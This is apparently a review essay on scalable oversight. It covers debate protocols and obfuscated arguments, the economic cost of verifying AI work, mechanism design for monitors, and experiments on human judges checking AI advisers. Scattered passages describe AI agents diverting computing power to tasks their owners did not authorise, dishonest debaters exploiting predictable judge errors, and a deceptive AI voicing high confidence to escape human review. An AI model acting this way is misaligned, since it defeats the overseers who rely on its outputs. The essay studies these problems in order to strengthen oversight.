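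They thought that many important decisions had no argument of either kind. Experts can be justifiably 90% confident of far more than they can prove to a layperson step by step, because their confidence rests on concepts and instincts they built up over many cases. The finding came from people debating a limited set of physics questions, so it doesn't show how often obfuscation would succeed elsewhere. But the two conditions reappear in the later theorems.

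### Letting the opponent be unsure

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026, revised from a 2025 paper) proposes a debate in which an honest opponent who can't name the flaw in an argument only has to estimate how likely one is. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this process on the chosen sub-claim until they reach something a person can judge. Alice earns points in proportion to Bob's errors, but only if she gets their direction right.

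Suppose a debater splits a false claim into ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor her opponent, Bob, knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever she picks is probably true, so his estimate is only ten percentage points off. If she hides the flaw again at the next level, his estimate will be about one point off, and she gains almost nothing by obfuscating.

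But Bob can treat an honest argument the same way. If all ten of Alice's sub-claims are true and her conclusion needs every one of them, he can still say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He has then declared her conclusion false, yet he gives each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true, which is only ten percentage points too low. Alice can't earn much by correcting him, even though she is right.

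The protocol therefore works for honest provers only if their arguments are stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. An argument that needs ten sub-claims to all be true has a ρ of 10. An honest prover who can answer every sub-claim, and whose argument is stable enough, scores well whatever Bob does. Bob can keep a dishonest prover's average score low even when the argument is unstable, and he doesn't need much more computing power than the prover to do so. The protocol rejects a true claim if the only available argument for it is unstable, so the restriction makes the protocol less useful but not less safe.

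The computing bound can be very large because it contains a factor of 2³*ᵠ*, where *q* is the number of sub-claims at each level. For ten sub-claims, this factor is about a billion. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by how it defined stability. Three of its authors found and fixed the error.

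Barnes, commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem. That seems fair, because the theorem specifies which arguments escape obfuscation but doesn't show that the arguments people will need are of that kind.

### How fragility sets the cost of checking

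*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a protocol that gives the cost of checking more exactly. The debaters first agree on a rule for combining sub-claims (such as "the claim is true if most of them are"), a number of levels *d*, and a limit on how fragile each part of the argument may be. The debate then runs as follows.

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She divides her claim into *q* sub-claims and says whether each is true. Her answers, combined by the agreed rule, must give the claim she is defending, or she loses.
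3. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her sub-answers. If the sensitivity exceeds the limit, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise Bob picks one sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and Alice must defend it in the same way.
5. After *d* levels, a person judges the last sub-claim. Alice wins if her answer agrees with the person's, and Bob wins if it doesn't.

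The measure in step 3 is called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. A set of sub-answers is sensitive if reversing all of them together would reverse the conclusion. Bob gives each sub-answer a weight, making the total as small as possible while ensuring that every sensitive set weighs at least 1. This minimum total is ρ. He then picks each sub-claim with probability proportional to the weight of its sub-answer.

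If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting her wrong sub-answers would reverse it, so those wrong answers form a sensitive set. Their weights add up to at least 1 out of a total of ρ, so Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one of them. The same holds at every level, so a single debate exposes a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. Bob only has to understand how the conclusion depends on its parts, not where the mistake is.

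Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If fewer than half actually do, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4, and a random pick finds a false one about a quarter of the time. If Alice says that only 50 papers do, a single error would remove the majority, so each of the 50 needs a weight of 1 and ρ is 50.

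The number of debates needed grows in proportion to ρᵈ. With three levels, all as fragile as the first, ρᵈ is 64 in the first case and 125,000 in the second. Checking the whole argument would mean judging all 970,299 (99³) of its simplest claims. The same calculation for other majorities, with ρ rounded up, gives the following.

| Papers said to support the claim | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ | ρ³ |
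|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 99 | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |
| 51 of 99 | 2 | 26 | 17,576 |
| 55 of 99 | 6 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 60 of 99 | 11 | 6 | 216 |
| 66 of 99 | 17 | 4 | 64 |
| 99 of 99 | 50 | 2 | 8 |

Using 51 papers at each level instead of 50 cuts the work to about a seventh. These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. To expose a false answer 95% of the time, Bob would need about 190 debates at ρ = 4 and about 374,000 at ρ = 50, which saves little compared with judging everything.

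When a conclusion needs all *n* of its sub-claims, rather than a comfortable majority, ρ is *n* and random checks save nothing. The chain of steps at the start of this section is an example. Splitting a chain of 1,024 steps in half ten times gives ρ = 2 and *d* = 10, and 2¹⁰ is again 1,024. Length adds so much checking there because every step is necessary. A formal proof also fails if any step is wrong, but a computer can easily check them all.

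Laws and contracts can be fragile too. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who drafted laws containing a few phrases that gave him enormous power, which the legislators who passed the laws didn't notice. The safety of such a law depends on every phrase, so a reader who checks only a sample will probably miss the few that matter.

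Compared with the prover-estimator debate, this protocol gives a guarantee for each individual question, and honest play is the best strategy for both sides whatever the other does. But an honest Alice still needs an argument that is robust at every level, and she must be able to answer all its sub-claims. If the truth rests on 50 papers out of 99, the fragility limit can make her lose even though she is telling the truth.

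### Whether a better protocol could do better

Li and colleagues also proved that, under the same assumptions, no protocol can use far fewer human judgements. Their proof treats Bob and the judge as one honest checker who sees the argument's whole structure, can question Alice freely, and can request human judgements on *m* of the simplest claims. If every part of the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, some other possible set of human judgements would reverse the right answer but change the checker's chance of accepting by at most *m*/ρᵈ.

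The reason is that some set of simple claims is enough to reverse the conclusion, and a checker with *m* questions, however intelligent, has little chance of asking about any of them. With 1,000 questions and ρᵈ at 125,000, the checker's chance of accepting differs by at most 0.8 percentage points between a case where the answer is right and one where it is wrong. To be right 95% of the time in both cases, the checker needs at least 0.9 × ρᵈ questions, or 112,500.

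This quantifies a verification threshold. Someone who can make on the order of 10,000 checks can go six levels deep when ρ is 4, but only two when ρ is 50. The number of checks needed rises steadily as an argument gets more fragile, but it multiplies with each added level, so one more level can turn an argument that person could check into one far beyond their capacity.

The lower bound assumes that human judgement is a black box and that the answers to the simplest claims may be unrelated. Real judgements have patterns, however. Someone who has assessed forty drug trials from the same laboratory can make a good guess about the forty-first, and a checker who could rely on such patterns might need far fewer questions. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could know the inner workings of human judgement well enough to use methods like Shamir's, but they don't rule out weaker assumptions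 about its structure.

Chen and colleagues show that if the oracle's answers follow a polynomial of low degree, their verifier needs to consult it only once, with no second AI. They also need no second AI when a calculation is robust, meaning that its result survives changes to a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers. In the version that needs the fewest checks, the verifier checks on the order of 1/ε answers, however many the calculation uses. If the calculation could survive errors in 1% of a million answers, a few hundred checks might be enough. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) also requires calculations to be robust.

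Robustness is therefore still needed without an opponent, unless the oracle has some special structure or somebody vouches for its answers. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) relies on such vouching. If a laboratory digitally signs each test result, a company can check an AI's claims about a drug without repeating the tests, no matter how fragile the calculation is. But the company must trust the laboratory to run good tests and sign only genuine results, because the signature proves only where a result came from.

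Robustness depends partly on how someone builds the argument. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. An adviser can also look for a second line of evidence. If a conclusion depends on one fact, asking ten people about that fact makes the judgement of it more reliable, but the conclusion still depends on it.

### When the judge is wrong about the simplest claims

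Nearly all these theorems define the judge's answers to the simplest claims as correct. An error rate that would be harmless in a single debate can make repeated debates unreliable, because errors compound as they do in long chains. Suppose an honest Alice must win all 190 debates needed at ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, each ending with one human judgement. If the judge is right 99% of the time, she wins them all only about 15% of the time.

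If judges make mistakes independently, a majority vote corrects most of them. A majority of three people who are each right 99% of the time is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and Alice then survives about 94% of the time. Voting doesn't correct mistakes that people share, and these are also the most useful to a dishonest debater. Among 970,299 simple claims, a judge who is right 99% of the time misjudges about 9,700, and a debater who can predict which ones can build an argument around them.

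*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a partial remedy. It assumes that people are wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions, without knowing which. Bob may overwrite the judge's answers on up to that fraction of questions, in whatever way helps him most, so Alice can win only if her argument would survive any pattern of errors that rare. Handling shared mistakes this way requires still more robust arguments, and the analysis again gives both debaters unlimited computing power.

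A person's error rate also depends on which questions they are asked. People may be wrong about 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters can steer towards strange questions that people rarely meet otherwise, and people could be wrong about nearly all of those. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats the person as fallible and requires two numbers for each application: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. This makes the assumption about human error explicit, but someone still has to measure both numbers on the questions that will actually come up.

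The computer scientist Wei Dai asked Irving how to measure ε when many of the questions have no known right answer. Irving suggested comparing ordinary judges with larger, more expert teams that take more time. Failing that, he said, developers could raise ε until the requirement interfered with useful work and then lower it a little, an option he admitted "isn't amazing". The first method works only if the better-resourced team is more likely to be right, and the second sets ε by convenience, regardless of the true error rate.

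## Models of cost: when a check is possible but unaffordable

The theorems on debate give the number of human judgements a check needs, but they don't cover whether anyone will pay for those judgements. For much everyday advice, the price of a check may matter more than whether one is possible.

Buck Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues that AI safety researchers think too much about actions that nobody could understand. Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, expects that people could understand almost any single action if they investigated it for long enough, but that AI systems will take far too many actions for people to investigate each one this way. Scalable oversight, the search for methods that let weaker judges supervise stronger AI systems, would then be useful mainly because it reduces the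 work each check takes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's AI systems submit 10,000 changes to its software each week and its reviewers have 1,500 hours to check them, or nine minutes per change. If it takes two hours to understand a change properly, the reviewers can understand any single change, but only 750 of the 10,000. A reply in the comments on the essay also uses code review as an example. The reviewer has to judge how good the AI's code is and whether it adds a security hole, which requires understanding parts of the program, the AI's tests and the purpose of the change.

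Longer outputs take more checking. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) considers documents that are equally likely to contain two false claims or none. A checker who tests claims at random, and wants to be 80% sure that a document that passes has no errors, must test 5 claims out of 10 but 40 out of 80. Ten tests cover every claim in a ten-claim document, but an eighty-claim document that passes ten tests still has a 43% chance of containing errors.

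How much people can spend on each check also depends on what the check is for. Developers who use checks to train an AI can check a sample, and Shlegeris points out that if larger models learn from fewer examples, developers could spend much more on each one. A company that wants to stop harmful actions has to review every action that might be harmful, and its AI systems may sit idle during the review, so a team with enough reviewers can still be too slow.

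Shlegeris accepts that the price view has a limit. Some actions may be so subtle that checking one would cost more than the whole AI project, which would make the check as good as impossible. He thinks such actions are implausible for the first AI systems powerful enough to transform the world, because he expects those systems not to be much smarter than people. That reason gets weaker as the capability gap grows. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* predicts that avoiding deference will become increasingly uncompetitive and then infeasible, probably on some tasks well before others. One example it gives of work that people can't check effectively is making it safe to defer to the next generation of AI. That work is open-ended and gives little feedback, so a larger budget may not buy a better check.

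### Two costs and four zones

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (February 2026), Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu apply the price view to a whole economy. They give each task two costs:

cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = wage × feedback delay ÷ experience

Feedback delay is the time until an outcome is known, which is milliseconds for a programming error that a compiler catches and years for a venture capital investment. Experience lowers the cost of checking because an expert can often predict an outcome without waiting for it. Firms automate a task if automation costs less than the human wage, and people can afford to check the task if checking costs less than the verification budget *B*, the most anyone will pay for the check. These two limits divide tasks into four zones.

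| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **AI cheaper than a person** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Person cheaper than AI** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

The measurability gap is the share of tasks that AI can do affordably minus the share that people can check affordably. It can be negative even when much of what AI does goes unchecked. Suppose 30% of tasks are ones that AI can do and people can check affordably (the Safe Industrial Zone), 20% are ones that only AI can do affordably and people can't check (the Runaway Risk Zone), 40% are ones that people can check but AI can't do (the Human Artisan Zone), and 10% are neither (the Pure Tacit Zone). AI can then do 50% of tasks and people can check 70%, so the gap is minus 20 percentage points, but 40% of the tasks that AI does go unchecked. Catalini and colleagues note that the gap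 can be negative and define the unchecked share separately. The gap and the unchecked share are equal only when AI can do every task affordably.

### How slower feedback makes a check unaffordable

A task can leave the Safe Industrial Zone without any change in the AI. In an example with invented numbers, a bakery company uses an AI, at £2 per recipe, to adjust recipes so that bread stays fresh longer. A food scientist who earns £80 an hour checks each recipe with the help of the company's laboratory, which reports after 40 working hours. The scientist's experience score is 8, so the check costs £80 × 40 ÷ 8 = £400, which is within the £1,000 the company will pay per check.

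The company then closes its laboratory and sends samples to an outside one, so the check takes 160 working hours and costs £1,600. The task moves to the Runaway Risk Zone even though the AI's ability and the scientist's skill haven't changed, because the longest delay the company can afford is 1,000 × 8 ÷ 80 = 100 hours.

The company could hire a more experienced scientist. If the wage stayed the same, a scientist with a score just above 12.8 would bring the cost back within budget. But Catalini and colleagues suggest that experts' wages may rise faster than their experience. If wages rose with the square of experience, a scientist with a score of 12.8 would earn about £205 an hour, and the check would cost £2,560.

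The formula's assumption that the cost grows in proportion to the delay is questionable. The paper's reason is that the checker remains responsible for the outcome until it arrives. That makes sense for an investor who has to answer for a decision years later, but the food scientist can do other work while the laboratory runs its tests. If a check takes five hours of the scientist's time, it costs £400 in wages however slow the laboratory is. Waiting has other costs, since the company must either hold back the new recipe or sell untested bread, but these need not depend on the scientist's wage. The formula may therefore put too many slow tasks in the Runaway Risk Zone.

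The budget for checking matters as much as the cost. A company sets this budget according to what a mistake would cost the company itself, so it will probably spend too little if other people bear part of the harm. Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that would make firms raise the budget, *B*. But Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, finds that more spending on checks doesn't necessarily make people better off. The paper models firms whose AI agents divert computing power to tasks their owners didn't authorise. If every firm checks more and keeps the same AI capacity, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which partly restores the agents' incentive to divert. It can help if firms together shift a little spending from AI capacity to checking, because this reduces diversion without sacrificing useful production.

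### Abrupt for a task, gradual for an economy

In the Catalini model, checking a task goes from affordable to unaffordable as soon as its cost reaches *B*. But an economy has many tasks with different delays, so they reach the limit at different times. Suppose delays are spread evenly between 0 and 200 hours and all checkers have the food scientist's original wage, experience and budget. They can afford to check the half of tasks with delays under 100 hours. If they lose a tenth of their experience, the limit falls to 90 hours and the share to 45%. Checking ends for one task in twenty, which is a small change for the economy as a whole.

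The change would be abrupt if many tasks had nearly the same delay. If 60% of tasks depended on laboratories that took 95 hours, the same loss of experience would make all those tasks unaffordable to check at once.

Individual workers may also change their behaviour abruptly. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task personally, delegate it to an AI and check the result, or delegate it without checking. Each extra delegated task brings the same expected gain or loss, so the best choice is to delegate everything or nothing.

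In the paper's main numerical example, the worker succeeds at 75% of tasks and the AI at 65%. Under the same formulas, a fairly efficient worker reaches a point where a tiny improvement in spotting errors makes it worthwhile to switch to delegating every task. The worker then catches about 35% of the AI's errors, and the success rate falls slightly, to 74%. A better checker gets worse results here because, for the worker at least, the saved effort makes up for the lost accuracy. The switch becomes gradual if delegation takes more effort the more the worker does it.

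Huang and colleagues also show how to estimate the model's quantities, using data on one clinician who read 38 chest X-rays. The clinician alone got all 14 findings right in 17 cases, and the AI alone did so in 14. With the AI's help, the clinician got them all right in 15 cases and took about a third less time than alone. In the model's terms, checking took 62% as long as doing the work and caught about 9% of the AI's errors. Differences of two or three cases could easily be due to chance, and Huang and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration, not a test of the model.

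### Why skilled checkers may become scarce

Catalini and colleagues expect checking to become more expensive because people will have less experience. People gain experience by doing routine work and lose it over time. In the simpler version of the model, experience settles at

(routine work + simulated practice) ÷ rate of loss.

If people spend 80% of their time on routine work, do no simulated practice and lose 10% of their experience a year, their experience settles at 8, the food scientist's score. If AI takes over half of the routine work, their experience eventually falls to 4. Every check then costs twice as much, and the longest affordable delay drops from 100 hours to 50. Half of this decline in experience happens in about seven years, so firms that stop training juniors may not notice the damage for some time. The paper calls this the Missing Junior Loop.

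In a related mechanism, the Codifier's Curse, experts who correct an AI's work create training data that speeds up the automation of their own work. This leaves people with less routine work to learn from, though it doesn't directly erase anyone's experience. The paper's core equations don't include this effect.

Simulated practice could replace some of the lost work. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), a summary of the research, suggests that people could use AI to compress years of experience into months. But the paper itself argues that simulation can bring people up to the frontier of knowledge and not beyond it, because AI can also automate any task that people can simulate perfectly. Firms could also use AI to check AI cheaply, but according to the paper, the two systems would probably share blind spots.

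Catalini and colleagues assume most of this. They choose the cost formulas and the size of the penalty for shared blind spots, take wages, budgets and the growth of computing power as given, and assume that people do less routine work as AI becomes able to do more. Their conclusion that AI will eventually do every task affordably follows from a formula in which the cost of automation falls towards zero as computing power grows. Even the prediction that lost experience makes checks more expensive depends on wages staying the same. If wages rose with the square of experience, less experienced checkers would cost less per check, unless scarcity raised everyone's pay.

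The measurements come from other research, such as a cited study that found falling demand for entry-level workers in occupations exposed to AI. That finding supports the claim that fewer juniors are getting practice, but it doesn't show that there will be too few competent checkers. Without measurements of experience, feedback delays and budgets, the model can't be used to estimate how large the measurability gap is today. It also counts any check that someone pays for as a success, which leaves out the false alarms that can make checking worse than deferring to the AI.

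### Checking the adviser instead of the advice

The models so far assume that someone has to judge each piece of advice. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) shows that a weak monitor can sometimes make a stronger AI choose the right action even when the monitor doesn't know which action is right.

In their example, the right action is a number θ between 0 and 1, which could stand for the correct dose of a drug. The AI knows θ but would rather choose θ + *b*, where *b* is its bias. The monitor doesn't know θ, but it knows *b* and can attach a reward or penalty to each action *a*. The AI then chooses *a* to maximise

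−(*a* − θ − *b*)² + *r*(*a*),

where *r*(*a*) is the reward. If the monitor sets *r*(*a*) = −2*ba*, the AI does best by choosing exactly θ. Suppose the bias is 0.2 and the correct dose is 0.5. Without a penalty, the AI chooses 0.7. A penalty of 0.4 per unit of dose brings it down to 0.5. If the correct dose is 0.3, the same penalty moves the AI from 0.5 to 0.3, so the monitor never needs to know which dose is correct.

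Rewards work better here than simpler controls. With a bias of 0.3, a monitor who can only approve or reject does best by rejecting the AI's choice and using a fixed dose of 0.5, which gives an average squared error of 0.083. A monitor who can cap the dose can reduce the error to 0.054, and one who can set rewards can reduce it to zero.

These figures apply to a monitor that wants what the human wants. A biased monitor would use the rewards to steer the AI towards the action the monitor prefers, so giving it more power can leave the human worse off. Suppose the monitor prefers doses that are 0.1 too high and the AI has either no bias or a bias of 0.3. If the chance that the AI is biased is below about 9%, the human does best to let the monitor only approve or reject. Between about 9% and 12%, it is better to let the monitor limit the range of doses, and above that, to let it set rewards.

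Bergemann and colleagues prove that the human needs to know only an upper limit on the monitor's bias to avoid this problem. The monitor must choose from a menu of reward schedules, each of which cancels a particular AI bias. Every schedule also offers a large reward for either of two absurd actions far outside the normal range. If the monitor picks the schedule that matches the AI's true bias, the AI has no reason to take an absurd action. Otherwise the AI sometimes takes one, and the monitor loses more than it could gain by cheating. For example, a monitor that wants doses 0.1 too high might report an AI bias of 0.1 when the true figure is 0.2. With the absurd actions set at 1.8 and −0.8, the AI would choose 1.8 whenever the correct dose was above 0.9, and the monitor's average loss would rise from 0.010 to 0.056.

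The monitor must therefore know the AI's bias before the AI acts, and the rewards must depend on the action the AI takes. The monitor doesn't have to observe the correct answer. Instead of checking the advice, someone has to find out which way the AI leans, and by how much, without taking its word for it. The model assumes that the AI is competent, since the AI always knows θ.

This could greatly reduce the work of oversight, because one measurement of an adviser's bias might cover thousands of recommendations. That would ease the volume problem that worries Shlegeris. But the model assumes that the bias is the same whatever the right answer is, and no single penalty corrects an adviser that lies only on a few chosen questions. Knowing the bias also helps only someone who controls the adviser's rewards. In Pinter's main model, the owner knows exactly what the AI agent wants but still can't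 stop it from diverting computing power, because the owner can't change its rewards.

The absurd actions that keep a biased monitor truthful also magnify the effect of an honest monitor's measurement errors. If an honest monitor underestimates the bias by 0.05, the simple penalty leaves the dose 0.05 too high, a squared error of 0.0025. With the menu and the same absurd actions, the AI would choose 1.8 in 5% of cases, and the average squared error would be about 0.036, nearly fifteen times as large.

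Bergemann and colleagues suggest that a monitor might learn the bias by reading the AI's written reasoning. The monitor could also compare the AI's past recommendations with answers that people have since confirmed. This comparison would require outcome checks on at least some questions, and the AI might have a different bias on the questions nobody can check.

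## Experiments with human judges

In cost models, any check that someone carries out counts as a success. Since 2022, researchers have been testing whether people can catch errors made by a system more knowledgeable than they are. They give people questions too hard for them and an AI adviser that is sometimes wrong, then count how often the people answer correctly.

That count means little without a baseline. The natural baseline is a person who accepts every answer the adviser gives, but some of the best-known early experiments used one that was easier to beat.

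### The first experiments

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues let people chat with a language model about exam-style questions and questions on long reading passages. People using the model did better than people alone or the model alone, which suggested that ordinary conversation might be enough to supervise a more knowledgeable system.

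*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single expert argues for one answer. The experimenters chose which answer the expert had to defend, and half the time it was the wrong one. The experts could read a text that the judges couldn't see. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy.

Khan and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), used AI models of different strengths as the experts. Judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. But in debates, more persuasive experts made judges more accurate. Wen and colleagues (2024) found that training could make a model's wrong answers more convincing to people.

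Khan's result shows that people got worse at telling a true one-sided case from a false one as the consultants making the case improved. It doesn't show that better advisers leave people worse off. Someone who always agrees with a consultant who defends the wrong answer half the time will be right half the time, however clever the consultant is. But an ordinary adviser gives the answer it rates most likely, so someone who always agrees with it is right more often as it improves.

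The assigned sides also make the test too easy. If an adviser is right half the time, checking helps when the checker rejects wrong answers more often than right ones (*d*/*f* above 1). If the adviser is right 75% of the time, *d*/*f* must be above 3. Debate can therefore beat consultancy and still do worse than accepting a good adviser's answers without checking.

### Cross-examining a model that is usually right

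Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, compared people with an adviser that gave its own answers. Study 1 had 192 participants, who each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language with a strict grammar. The adviser, GPT-3.5, had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers tested it beforehand. Participants knew only that it was usually but not always right.

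Participants first answered alone, then questioned the model, typically for about seven minutes, and answered again. They couldn't use any other source. The instructions included techniques that Bowman's participants had found useful, such as resetting the conversation and asking again to see whether the model contradicted itself.

The participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% with the model, which was still significantly below the model's own 75%. Offering a £6 bonus for a good questioning strategy made no difference.

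The published figures are enough to apply the *d*/*f* test. Participants saw 192 questions on which the model's original answer was wrong and got 72 of them right, so *d* was about 0.38. Their overall accuracy was 71%, so they must have rejected about 18% of the model's right answers, which makes the ratio about 2.1. They needed a ratio of 3 to match someone who accepted every answer. At that rate of false alarms, they would have had to catch more than half of the model's errors.

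Even 0.38 is generous. When the researchers read the 72 conversations, they found that in 20 of them the model had changed its mind and supported the right answer, so the participant hadn't needed to reject anything. In another 12, the participant had apparently clicked the wrong button, used outside knowledge or learned nothing useful from the conversation. That leaves 40 cases, or 21% of the model's errors, in which people caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from what it told them. This is hardly more than the 18% of right answers they rejected. (Nobody sorted the rejected right answers in the same way, and the model may have talked people out of some of those too.)

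Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions won't work on a model that deceives competently, or one whose false beliefs are consistent. When they had a model imitate one participant's questioning method on 72 new questions, accuracy rose from 75% to 85%. But the participant's long exchanges seem mainly to have made the adviser reconsider its answers, so the improvement came from better advice rather than better checking.

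Before the conversation, half of the participants also read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. They finished at 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but they hadn't improved significantly more. In an exploratory analysis, they did better on the questions the model got wrong, with no sign of a matching loss on the ones it got right. Reading both sides seems to have made them less ready to follow the model in general. It also made their stated probabilities less accurate, because people who confidently follow an adviser that is right 75% of the time are usually right.

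### Twenty minutes of online research

Seven minutes with no outside sources is a harsh test, so Study 2 gave people more time and internet access. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 questions each, on similar subjects, at $17.50 a question. For each question, the freelancers read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online without using AI. About half of them also received a list of points to look up, written by GPT-4. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time.

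The freelancers were right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it, and accepting every answer unread would have been at least as accurate. If everyone took the suggested 20 minutes, they spent about 1,700 hours on research in total.

The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. A wrong answer usually contains many correct statements, and each one that a search confirms can seem to support the conclusion. The second batch of freelancers earned an extra $15 for every correct answer, but they also became more confident in wrong answers.

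The lists may have been poor. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. In the first batch of 67 people, those with the list did slightly worse than those without it (72% versus 74%), but the difference disappeared in the second batch.

Ten other people answered the same questions with web searches and no AI, and averaged 73%. Their scores varied far more than those of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers. Two got about 90% and 88%, better than any of the 106, and two others got 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the answers lowered the best researchers' scores, but the narrower range among the 106 suggests that the answers moved people's scores towards the model's own.

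A person's independent opinion would have been useful even without raising accuracy. If GPT-4 is right 75% of the time, a person working alone is right 73% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on about 62% of two-choice questions and be right on 89% of those. GPT-4 will be right only slightly more than half the time when they disagree, so people could use the disagreements to find the answers that need more work. Someone who reads the AI's answer first and then looks for support loses much of this information.

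### When people know something the adviser doesn't

Bowman's participants outperformed their model, but Recchia's did not. To find out why, Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed Bowman's data, which included about 400 conversations on factual questions and a replication of the same size. Participants who ended up with the right answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong. In the replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8, respectively. If cross-examination had been exposing the model's errors, longer conversations should have led to the right answer more often. In the reading-comprehension task, conversation length made no difference.

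The researchers suggest that on the factual questions, many people gave their own answer if they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. The evidence is only suggestive, since people probably also talk longer about questions they find hard. But this would explain how people could beat the model without being able to judge its arguments, though they could correct it only on questions they already knew the answer to.

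Suppose a person knows a fraction *k* of the answers and defers to the model on the rest, and the model is right with probability *p* whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they are right with probability *k* + (1 − *k*)*p*, which is *k*(1 − *p*) more than the model alone. A person who knows 30% of the answers adds 12 percentage points to a model that is right 60% of the time, but only 1.5 points to one that is right 95% of the time. If the model correctly answers every question the person can, the person adds nothing, even if the model gets many other questions wrong. The human contribution shrinks as models correctly answer more of the questions people can answer, even if people's own knowledge stays the same.

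This agrees with the largest review of the field, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. As Recchia and colleagues summarise it, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The pair usually beat both when people were better than the AI, and usually did worse than the AI when the AI was better. Pairs lost accuracy on decisions but gained on creating content. The overall loss didn't appear in the studies from 2022 and 2023 taken separately, so it is less certain than the pattern of when pairs gain or lose.

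People still know some things that AI systems don't. Shi and colleagues found that people's errors correlated less with a model's errors (0.41) than two different models' errors did with each other (0.60). On one test of spotting hidden motives in conversations, by Xu and colleagues, people were good at noticing social manipulation, while the AI noticed technical threats. Using such differences requires knowing which questions to give to people.

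### Giving people only the doubtful answers

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared people with an AI fact-checker on a realistic task. The Google DeepMind team took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models and had both judge whether each sentence was accurate. The AI, which used a search engine, was right on 87.7% of them. Individual people, who could also search, were right on 75.1%, and their majority votes were right on 80.6%.

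The researchers ran the AI up to 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. They kept the AI's verdict when more than 62% of the runs agreed and otherwise used the majority vote of people who had judged the sentence unaided. This rule left 280 sentences, about 15% of the total, to people. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Combined accuracy rose to 89.3%.

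On the other 1,638 sentences, the same figures imply that the AI was right about 92% of the time and majority votes about 82%. Letting people overrule the AI everywhere would have thrown away far more than it gained. (The researchers picked the 62% cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which flatters the result a little, though a range of other cut-offs also worked.)

The researchers then tried nine ways of helping people with the doubtful sentences. Showing the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to as much as 86% where the AI was right, but significantly lowered it where the AI was wrong. Only showing search results and quotations from web pages, with no reasoning or verdict, significantly improved overall accuracy. With this help, people were right on 79.3% of the sentences the AI got right, up from 71.3%, and on 64.0% of those it got wrong, which was no worse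 than without help. They therefore caught 64% of the AI's errors and rejected 21% of its right verdicts, a ratio of 3.1 on sentences where only 1.5 was needed. Combined accuracy reached 91.3%.

In a later round, the same pool of raters, now more practiced, scored 82.7% on all the sentences without help. Evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the doubtful sentences, and the AI's full output (reasoning, verdict and confidence) reduced it. Dividing the work by the AI's confidence still helped, with a combined accuracy of 90.3%.

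This approach depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong. Its confidence was a good guide to its accuracy in fact-checking, but Xu and colleagues found that on tests of detecting deception, a model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. A human check would matter most on these questions. A deceptive AI could also express high confidence in a wrong answer, and nobody would then send the question to a person.

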